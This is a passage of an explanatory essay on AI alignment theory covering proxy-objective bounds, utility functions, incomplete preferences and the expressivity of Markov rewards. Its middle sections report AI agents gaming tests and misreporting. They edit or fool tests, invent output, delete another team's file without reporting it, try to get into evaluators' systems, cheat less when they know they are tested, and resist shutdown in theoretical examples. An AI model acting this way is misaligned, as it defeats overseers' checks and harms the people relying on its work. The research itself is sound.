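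Two baselines define a catastrophe. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected reward from a policy chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and lie there. It would be useless, but not competent enough to do much damage. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the reward people can expect from an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a reward function chosen in ignorance of what they want. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function would rearrange the world to maximise that function. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be close to zero in the cases that worry them, and V₀ to be well above that.

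They call performance catastrophic when its expected true reward falls below a safety threshold V†. The threshold may lie anywhere between V₀ and V̄ + σ̄/2, slightly above V̄, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the random objective yields. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of the word, because with the threshold at V₀, an agent that left people slightly worse off than an idle one would count as catastrophic. In their more serious example, a coding agent that runs an energy grid is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a disastrous blackout.

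The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, then any proxy that keeps expected reward at or above the threshold must satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain.

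With a threshold of 0.5, D is about 4 bits when the baseline V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and about 9 bits when it is one in a million.

| Highest attainability | Bits needed, baseline 0.001 | Bits needed, baseline 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 1 in a million | 4 million (half a megabyte) | 9 million (1.1 megabytes) |
| 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion (half a terabyte) | 9 trillion (1.1 terabytes) |

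Making the baseline a thousand times worse only about doubles the amount of detail required, whereas making outcomes a million times less attainable multiplies it by a million. The strength of the theorem's result therefore depends mostly on how attainable outcomes are. Designers could easily supply half a megabyte, which is roughly the text of one novel, but half a terabyte is a million novels. Developers already train language models on more text than that, though only a fraction of it bears on what people want.

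### Why the agent needs a contingency plan

The factor 1/p comes from having to plan for outcomes that turn out to be impossible. A hospital that tells its robot to deliver by the corridor must also give it a second choice in case the corridor is blocked, a third in case the ward is closed, and so on. A proxy likewise ranks every outcome, and a capable agent goes down the ranking until it finds one it can bring about. If each outcome is attainable with probability p, independently of the others, the agent will go through 1/p outcomes on average to find one.

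The designers don't know where on the list the agent will stop, so the top 1/p entries must be good enough on average. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and an entry chosen without information is safe with probability 0.001. Raising this probability to 0.5 takes at least 4 bits. Because the rewards are independent, knowing about one entry doesn't help with the next, so a million entries take at least 4 million bits. The general proof replaces the list of attempts with an upper limit. No outcome can occur with a probability above p on average, so the agent's expected reward can't exceed the average reward of the top 1/p outcomes in the proxy's ranking.

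The bound applies to an average over the preferences that designers might have and the environments that the agent might meet. A short objective may still serve a particular hospital well, but according to the theorem, no method of writing short objectives will work well on average.

Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far more than half a terabyte. For a coding agent, an outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that one such record might take terabytes to specify, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such records. But D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to write down. With a threshold of 0.5, D would reach a terabyte only if the baseline were about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Good outcomes may really be that rare among all possible records, because almost every string of that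 length is noise. A short instruction could exclude the noise if designers could describe a whole class of outcomes at once, but the assumption of independent rewards prevents this.

### How much depends on the independence of rewards

If rewards were independent across outcomes, an agent could not use what it learned about how bad a blackout is at three o'clock to judge one at four. No objective that people use works this way. The instruction "avoid blackouts" covers a huge number of outcomes in two words, as long as the agent knows what a blackout is.

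A second theorem by Marklund and colleagues partly relaxes the independence assumption. It groups outcomes into cells, and the agent knows which outcomes are in each cell. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. Since a cell may contain many outcomes, it can be much easier to reach than any one of them.

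How much easier a cell is to reach than a single outcome depends on whether its outcomes become attainable together. Suppose the environment is deterministic and a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an attainability of one in a million. If the outcomes are all possible under the same conditions, the cell is as hard to reach as a single outcome, and the designers still need 4 million bits. If they are possible independently of each other, at least one will be possible in about 63% of environments, and the bound drops to about 6 bits.

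Marklund and colleagues defend the larger number by assuming that similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. This seems wrong for many tasks. A robot that can't deliver the medicine at exactly 31 seconds past ten can often deliver it a second later, and the hospital manager doesn't care which. Precise outcomes are hard to attain mainly because of details that don't matter to anyone, and a sensible division into cells ignores those details. The bound would remain high if preferences depended on fine distinctions that the agent could not predict. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms of generalisation to later work, and the practical importance of their result depends on that work.

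The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the agent can attain. Human preferences formed in the world, and people tend to value things the world can supply, such as food and company. If good outcomes are more attainable than bad ones, a shorter plan is enough for designers.

Another restriction is that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so they have to plan for every contingency. If they could first find out which outcomes were attainable, they would need good entries only for the environment they faced. In the example with a million contingencies, the bound for a single environment is about 4 bits. Designers who can answer questions as they arise are in a similar position. Marklund and colleagues suggest that people give feedback while watching the agent act, that the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and that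 it learn from its surroundings what people want. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with suitably limited capability can do better than the contemporary value even if its proxy holds very little information.

The theorem covers only outcome-based objectives. A designer who could refer to actions might tell the robot to stay where it is, without describing the resulting state of the world.

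### What current agents do with a flawed objective

The agents in both models optimise more thoroughly than any existing system. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters, so it isn't explicitly maximising an objective when people use it, though it may behave as if it were. Experiments can test the weaker claim that agents exploit a gap between the objective and its purpose when they come across one.

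*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the automated tests for programming tasks so that they conflict with the written description and no correct program can pass. For instance, one task asks for a function that counts certain integers, and the altered test demands the answer 3 where the right answer is 2. The researchers instructed the agents to follow the description, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on large software projects when one test was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On small single-function tasks with one wrong test, it passed 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how often the test called a function so that they could return different outputs for the same input.

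More explicit instructions reduced cheating, though not equally for all models. On small tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in up to 92% of cases under loose instructions. Instructions to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to tailor code to the tests, cut that rate to 1%, and cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from more than 85% to 33%. On the larger tasks, giving agents a way to flag the problem and quit lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A few sentences contain very little information compared with the bound, yet they changed GPT-5's behaviour on a whole class of tasks, which is evidence that agents generalise far better than the assumption of independent rewards allows. Designers can't rely on this generalisation, however, since o3 still cheated in a third of cases under the stricter instructions.

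In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found similar behaviour outside programming. They gave models eight kinds of task that offered a high score for something the user would not want. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, an agent has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and the automatic check tests only the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the code for the check and then invented a summary. Every leading model they tested exploited the flaw at least sometimes in most settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason, and found that the training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, since the versions without this training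 often got stuck before they could cheat.

Rates of reward hacking reported in 2026 vary widely with the model and the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they range from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, recorded attempts in only 38 of 2,912 trials, and none of the agents that tampered with the grader raised their scores, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan that range from 0.8% of scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent in those tests, told to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. This is a small example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's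 mechanism, with disk space as the limited resource and the other team's work as the attribute the objective omitted.

Exploitation can be frequent enough to make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The model sometimes cheated, for example by hiding code in its draft answers that revealed the secret tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number reliable.

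It is less clear whether more capable agents cheat more often. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines tests in which models have to break into simulated computer systems while keeping to certain rules. It reports that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, but that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI attributes much of the variation to differences in training. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe how bad the best-scoring outcome is, not how often an agent pursues it. AISI also warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stayed the same. During a test that a configuration error had made impossible, one model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less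 secure systems.

The newest models' low rates of cheating are encouraging but hard to interpret, because a model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested may behave worse in use than its test results suggest. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a few days of tentative experiments in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of deliberately tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 did cheat often, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%.

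The remedy that both theoretical works recommend depends on people noticing that the agent is exploiting its objective, since they can't correct the objective otherwise. Asking the agent is an unreliable way to find out. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit to them, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention cheating either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and wrote that it might worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

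## What changes when actions are ranked instead of outcomes being scored

The theorems on omitted detail describe agents that look for the outcome with the best score, so one possible response is to build an agent "without a utility function". This can mean that the designers drop the numbers but keep the ranking, that they rank histories or actions instead of outcomes, or that they leave some pairs of options unranked. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* notes that people often argue for or against utility functions without explaining what they mean.

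### Dropping the numbers

Replacing scores with a ranking changes nothing if there are finitely many options and no chance is involved, since anyone can turn a total ordering into scores by numbering the options from worst to best. A robot that ranks faster deliveries higher will still prop open the fire door. The theorems on omissions also still hold. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent gives up an omitted attribute whenever this leads to a state it ranks even slightly higher, and the contingency plan in Marklund and colleagues' proof is itself a ranked list. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, accordingly counts preference orderings among the equivalents of utility functions.

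A ranking of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, can be represented by expected utility only if it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A total ordering can violate the continuity axiom, for example if it includes an absolute prohibition, and then expected utility can't reproduce it.

### Ranking histories instead of outcomes

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes (2021) distinguishes preferences over future states from all other kinds. An agent with preferences over future states compares two courses of action by looking at the world after they are finished, usually long after. An agent with other kinds of preferences may consider anything, including what happens along the way.

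Byrnes discusses a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and so on. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up eating, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen. Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between three cities, might likewise enjoy driving.

Some safety requirements, such as "The humans will remain in control", apply to a whole history and not just its final state. An agent that only had to ensure that humans ended up in control could take power from them now and return it much later.

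The problem with the wider view is that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Shah's example is a robot that only ever twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that is 1 for any history in which every action is the twitch its program produces at that point, and 0 for all other histories, though nobody built it to pursue anything. Grace notes that others made this observation before Shah. The bare claim that advanced AI will maximise utility is therefore compatible with any behaviour. It becomes a prediction only when someone adds what the utility function is about, for example that it covers only which pizza the customer ends up with.

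It is hard to say in general which utility functions should count. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers several restrictions and finds a problem with each. Requiring the function to be simple would exclude human values, which are complex. Requiring it to concern only states of the world would also exclude human values, since people would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring humans to understand it would exclude an AI that pursued the extrapolated values of an octopus.

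*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests testing whether an agent has a goal by comparing the lengths of programs that predict its behaviour. For an agent that always twitches, a program that models the world and works out the consequences of each possible twitch is longer than one that keeps printing "it twitches again", and predicts no better. A chess program has a goal by this test, because "it plays moves that tend to win" is far shorter than a list of its moves in every position.

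Heitzig (2024), in *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, looks instead at how the agent arrives at its actions. A real maximiser starts with a function and searches for whatever scores highest, but a function can also be made up afterwards to fit any deterministic program P. If f(x, y) equals 1 when y is P's output for input x, and 0 otherwise, then P's output always maximises f, even if P never searches for the highest score. Asking whether the agent searches is the most useful test for safety, because it takes a search to discover that the fire door is quicker. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, similarly suggests that clarifying what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop is sometimes more important than formally modelling its decision procedure.

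### Useful agents that care how they act

The freedom that makes the bare claim empty also means that an agent can maximise utility and still respect limits on its actions. Take a trading program R, the *reference agent*, which cares only about profit. A second agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it does what R would do in the same state, and 0 otherwise, so it is exactly as profitable as R. Its designers then change the function:

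- If R would do something legal, the agent gets 1 for copying R and 0 for anything else.
- If R would do something illegal, the agent gets 1 for making no trade and 0 for anything else.

This agent maximises a utility function, but it won't make an illegal trade for any amount of profit. But if its scores add up over time, it could gain by giving up one point to stop people from switching it off, since it would then collect points for longer. Scoring 0 for compliance and −1 for each violation removes that incentive.

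A filter on single actions can also leave a plan half finished. Suppose a hospital robot delivering medicine copies every permitted step of a reference robot whose route goes through a fire door. If the rules forbid using that door, the hospital robot will stop there without delivering the medicine. It would do better to copy a robot that planned within the rules from the start, as a chess program does by considering only legal moves.

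In the discussion under *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a critic objects to a similar construction because the agent only imitates another agent, so it either inherits that agent's properties or doesn't work. If R would gain power over its bank through thousands of legal trades, so will the agent that copies it. But the filter does limit what the agent inherits. R plans as though there were no filter, so its plans don't include ways around it, and any harm has to come from steps that are each legal. How much harm is still possible depends on R and on the law.

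The construction also requires someone to know what R would do. Developers might train R and then train a second system to imitate it except where R breaks the rules, at perhaps twice the cost. But R must not do any damage before they have copied it, so the method is more promising for systems about as capable as people than for much more capable ones.

Byrnes proposes a different design, in which an AI judges each plan by how well it fits two concepts: "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control". The AI picks a plan that fits both well. A plan to rewrite its own code to stop caring about human control would fit the second concept poorly, so the AI would have a reason to reject it.

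In a later exchange about Byrnes's post, a critic asked for a mathematical version of the proposal and a toy environment where it worked. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise concepts that extend over time, such as "going to the football game", although people use them easily. Byrnes described the post as a rebuttal to the claim that such research is doomed, not as a finished plan, and had since become somewhat more sceptical of the approach.

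Even a ranking of histories may miss what people want from an off switch. Suppose designers rank highest the histories in which nobody presses it, then those in which someone presses it and the agent stops, and last those in which someone presses it and the agent carries on. The agent then has a reason to keep people away from the switch. The critic who objected to imitation argued that people care about what *would* happen if they pressed it, which a single history doesn't record. Byrnes answered that designers could give low scores to histories in which the agent manipulates people. That requires designers to recognise manipulation. If they can't, they may have to rank policies, since a policy also covers what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

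### Do hard tasks require planning for outcomes?

Suppose someone listed every plan for beating a chess grandmaster and sorted the list by the chance of success. The top plans would probably add something to the chess moves, such as blackmailing the grandmaster, so that they would still work if the moves turned out badly. The worry is that hard tasks require this kind of search, and that, whatever its task, an agent that takes the most effective route will acquire resources and influence.

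Chess programs beat grandmasters by searching only among legal moves. A search that also included other actions might win slightly more often, but the narrow one wins often enough. The same may be true of other hard tasks that are isolated from the rest of the world, such as proving a theorem, where the search can stay within mathematics. Building a billion-dollar company is different because it depends on many other people with their own plans, and nobody can list the permitted moves in advance.

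Long projects seem to require some pursuit of goals. *Context-dependent consequentialism* grants that an AI carrying out a six-month research project as a human would must identify an objective, divide it into smaller ones, and test and revise its plans. It questions whether the AI must therefore have one fixed goal that it pursues in every context and would want to seize resources to achieve. A human researcher can plan such a project well without wanting to take control of the laboratory.

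Byrnes accepts that powerful AI will have preferences about the distant future, and criticises people who think they can build it without them. But an agent can have other preferences too. People have both kinds and still invented rocket engines. An AI that cared only about future paperclips would make more of them than one that also cared about human control. Byrnes regards this as unavoidable, since any concern for people has the same effect. For example, an AI that wants humans to flourish is less powerful than one free to remove the atmosphere's oxygen to keep its factories from rusting.

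Training may still favour outcomes, because they are easier to check than actions. A bank can calculate its profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models exploit flawed tasks more often, which fits this concern. The finding suggests that developers who want agents to care about how they act will have to train for it deliberately, but it does not show that such agents would be unable to do hard tasks.

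### Leaving pairs unranked

An agent with unranked pairs violates the completeness axiom, so expected utility theory no longer describes its preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* uses a choice of pizzas to show why utilities can't represent such preferences. Someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have equal utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

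Each option can have a range of utilities instead. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a model in which one option beats another if its whole range is higher, and the two are unranked if their ranges overlap. Suppose a hospital manager rates the corridor between 9 and 10, the ward between 2 and 5, and the fire door between 1 and 4. The corridor beats the other two routes, which are unranked, so the robot may take either of them if the corridor is closed. A rational agent only has to avoid options that another available option beats. Its choices therefore reveal less about its preferences, since a robot that goes through the ward might not prefer it to the fire door.

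The usual argument against unranked pairs is that they make an agent a *money pump*, which others can exploit through a series of trades. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent owns a scanner that comes with a year's free servicing. It has no preference between the scanner and a set of incubators, with or without the servicing.

| Offer | Agent's view | What it owns if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap A+ (scanner with servicing) for B (incubators) | No preference | B |
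| Swap B (incubators) for A (scanner without servicing) | No preference | A |

If the agent accepts both offers, it gives up the servicing for nothing, even though it knew about both offers from the start. Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this type in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality.

Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the agent's preferences never required it to accept both offers. It can follow a rule of refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down the scanner with servicing, it keeps the incubators when offered the scanner without servicing. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer the scanner to the incubators.

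Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can plan ahead. Suppose it can take X now, or wait and choose between Y and Z. It waits only if at least one of them is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule forbids Y and the agent has to take Z. Taking Z would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have waited.

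The rule applies only after the agent has turned down the better scanner, so it does not amount to a preference for the incubators over the plain scanner. An identical agent that started with the incubators could still swap them for the plain scanner. Like the twitching robot, the purchasing agent maximises some utility function over histories, but it has none over the equipment it buys.

Thornley's title refers to the common claim in AI safety that theorems show an agent must either act as if it maximised expected utility or risk choosing a strategy it considers worse than another available one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about avoiding such strategies. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked the completeness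 assumption.

Shah answered with a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on every swap between two worlds and nobody can pump money from it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but said that avoiding cycles is not enough for expected utility. Shah also acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap. The two largely agreed on the mathematics but differed over whether earlier writers had made a serious error. Shah thinks that the case for AI risk needs a separate reason to expect goal-directed systems and that plausible reasons exist.

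*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) extends the reply to choices that involve chance. It starts from a choice rule that *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) proposed for agents with incomplete preferences. Under Bradley's rule, the agent eliminates every option that is worse than another, then any option it considers exactly equal to an eliminated one. Petersen also requires the agent to choose a plan that no other remaining plan beat at an earlier stage. An agent that plans ahead this way provably never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

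An agent that must stay consistent with its past choices might eventually behave as though it ranked every pair of options. Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict which it will reach, but it could have set off towards either. When unforeseen options appear, the agent may in practice act as though it ranked some of the pairs it can't compare. But Petersen proves that if the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two within a group but none across groups, its choice stays open between at least one option from each group.

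Thornley hopes to use pairs of options that an agent doesn't rank to build agents that don't resist shutdown. The researcher John Wentworth objected that safety depends on how the agent behaves once it starts acting. He imagined an agent that starts by choosing a plan in which nobody presses the off switch. It would then stop people from pressing the switch, even though it could have chosen a different plan at first. Wentworth allowed that this might misread the proposal, and an agent that chooses at random between unranked options may behave differently. Still, his objection is a fair warning that avoiding money pumps doesn't make an agent safe.

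### When ethics supplies no total ordering

Money pump arguments concern which preferences an agent can have without being exploited. Eckersley argues that some agents ought to have unranked pairs, because there may be no acceptable total ordering to give them. The argument concerns systems that make decisions about people's lives, such as autonomous weapons or software that allocates doctors' time, and it rests on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. In the simplest theorem, four plausible conditions lead to a cycle. The numbers here are illustrative, and welfare above zero means a life worth living.

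| World | Population | Comparison that one condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A million people at 100 | At least as good as World 4, where lives are barely worth living |
| 2 | The same million at 101, plus a vast number at 1 | At least as good as World 1, since the million are better off and the added lives are worth living |
| 3 | As many people as in World 2, all at 2 | At least as good as World 2, since it is equal |
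| 4 | As many people as in World 3, all at 3 | Better than World 3, since everyone is better off |

World 4 is therefore better than World 1, but World 1 is at least as good as World 4. Every total ordering violates one of the four conditions. Learning the ordering from human judgements doesn't help, because people's answers about pairs of worlds reflect the same conflict. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build one into a machine while there is so little agreement on which one to accept.

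Eckersley proves that a partial ordering must leave at least two of these comparisons open. If only the comparison between Worlds 1 and 4 were open, the other three would settle it by transitivity.

The designers could instead give the system probabilities over total orderings, such as a 70% chance that one world is better than another. Every total ordering violates at least one condition in a cycle of n conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. With four conditions, the system has to accept a violation probability of at least 25% for one of them.

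Eckersley's theorems don't determine what an agent should do when it faces an open comparison. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but Eckersley finds none of these ideal. If the agent has probabilities for which action is best, it could take the most likely one when it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Anything it does, including nothing, will sometimes violate a condition, so the argument for unranked pairs is strongest where a person is available to decide. That argument is also about ranking outcomes, so it isn't a particular reason to rank actions instead.

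Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents will almost always try to disempower others if their objectives are open-ended and involve no uncertainty. Eckersley also conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives, but offers no proof of either conjecture. The exception in the second conjecture is large, because people who can switch an agent off threaten nearly every objective it might have.

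## Which rankings can be rewritten as a reward function

Designers who have chosen a ranking may still have to turn it into a reward function, because most reinforcement learning methods require one. This is usually a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Some rankings can't be expressed exactly as a Markov reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers a designer who knows the task and an agent that responds only to rewards. The designer can state the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length. An ordering of histories can express a task such as "Reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach a nearer point in under twenty." A reward function *realises* a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected total reward from the starting state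 and every other policy has less. A looser definition allows the acceptable policies to have different expected totals, as long as each total is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. A reward function realises an ordering if the totals follow the designer's order wherever the designer gave one. For each of the three forms, there are tasks that no Markov reward realises.

### Two fire doors

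Suppose a hospital robot goes back and forth along a corridor with a fire door at each end. At each door, it either shuts the door behind it or leaves it open. The fire officer accepts one open door but not two, because smoke could spread through the corridor if both were open. The robot's state is the door it has reached. With two actions in each of two states, it has four policies, and the officer accepts three of them.

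A policy's total reward is what it earns at the first door plus what it earns at the second. Let *a* be the total earned at the first door by always shutting it, and *a*′ the total earned there by always leaving it open. Let *b* and *b*′ be the corresponding totals for the second door.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward | Total per round trip if each shut door earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut both doors | Yes | *a* + *b* | 2 |
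| Leave only the first open | Yes | *a*′ + *b* | 1 |
| Leave only the second open | Yes | *a* + *b*′ | 1 |
| Leave both open | No | *a*′ + *b*′ | 0 |

If shutting both doors, worth *a* + *b*, is as good as leaving only the first open, worth *a*′ + *b*, then *a* = *a*′. If it is also as good as leaving only the second open, worth *a* + *b*′, then *b* = *b*′. Leaving both open is worth *a*′ + *b*′, which then equals *a* + *b*, so it is as good as the other three policies. No Markov reward can therefore make the three acceptable policies equally good and only the fourth worse.

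The looser version is possible. If the robot earns 1 for each door it shuts, leaving both open comes last. But the robot then has a reason to shut every door, including one the officer doesn't mind being left open.

Suppose instead that the corridor needs ventilation, so exactly one door should be open. The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *a*′ + *b* + *b*′, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher totals than the unacceptable ones, so even the looser definition can't be met. Of the 15 non-empty sets of acceptable policies the officer could choose, a Markov reward can realise 9 under the strict definition and 13 under the looser one.

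The difficulty arises because the value of shutting one door depends on what the robot does at the other. Many safety rules have this form. For instance, a rule might allow engineers to take either of two backup generators out of service, but not both.

Markov rewards also can't distinguish between policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. For example, two robots might both prevent anyone from pressing their off switch, and differ only in that the first would stop if someone pressed it. They earn the same reward, even if their designers prefer the first.

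### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an efficient method for finding a reward that realises a task, or showing that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the method also considers the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It computes how often each acceptable and fringe policy takes each action in each state. It then uses these frequencies to write the task as linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards. All acceptable policies must earn the same total reward, and every fringe policy must earn at least ε less. Linear programming finds rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε can't be positive, no Markov reward realises the set. In the two-door example, leaving both open is the only fringe policy, and the equations force ε to be zero.

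Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. An agent that starts from an unacceptable policy has to pass through the fringe to reach an acceptable one, so the starting policy is no better than some fringe policy, which is worse than all the acceptable ones.

The method is efficient only if rewards can take any value. If they must come from a short list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. The method can also look for one reward that works in several environments. But for some tasks, no single reward suits every environment, even though each environment has a suitable reward of its own. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will work in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

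The researchers tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that realised them, so failures also occur outside contrived examples. A reward could realise a set more often under the looser definition than under the strict one. Under the strict definition, the proportion of realisable sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

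Another experiment used a small grid with a goal worth 1, a fire worth −1 and a 35% chance that the agent would slip sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were so cautious that, beside the fire, they steered in a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly learned one of these policies from a reward built by the method. With the usual reward for reaching the goal and avoiding the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

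Safety doesn't always require a reward that realises the whole task, because an objective can be sufficient even if some acceptable policies aren't among its best. A designer who can describe one acceptable policy can give the robot 1 for each step that follows it and 0 for any other step. If the ventilation rule calls for exactly one open door, the designer can reward leaving the first door open and shutting the second. This reward is sufficient, but it ranks the other acceptable policy last, below leaving both doors open, so it could mislead a robot whose training stops early. The designer also has to know what the robot should do in every state, which is most of what the robot was supposed to work out.

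### Which preferences amount to maximising reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify the preferences that a Markov reward can represent. They start with preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories. If these satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and the agent can receive it in instalments, as the change in utility after each step. But an instalment may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the same step *t* comes before two possible futures, A and B. The axiom says that this step multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on A or B:

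u(*t*, then A) − u(*t*, then B) = γ(*t*) · (u(A) − u(B))

If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, this becomes

u(*t*, then A) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) · u(A)

where r(*t*) is the utility of the step by itself. Applying the formula to each step in turn gives a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if such a reward and discount exist. There is also a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs. Their discount can vary from step to step, whereas most reinforcement learning uses a fixed one.

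The requirement to leave exactly one door open violates the fifth axiom. Shutting the second door is better than leaving it open if the first is open, but worse if the first is shut. Under the axiom, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse their ranking. The remedy is to give the robot a memory of whether the other door is open. With that information in its state, a Markov reward can penalise the wrong combination. Bowling and colleagues cite later work confirming that adding information to the state solves problems of this kind.

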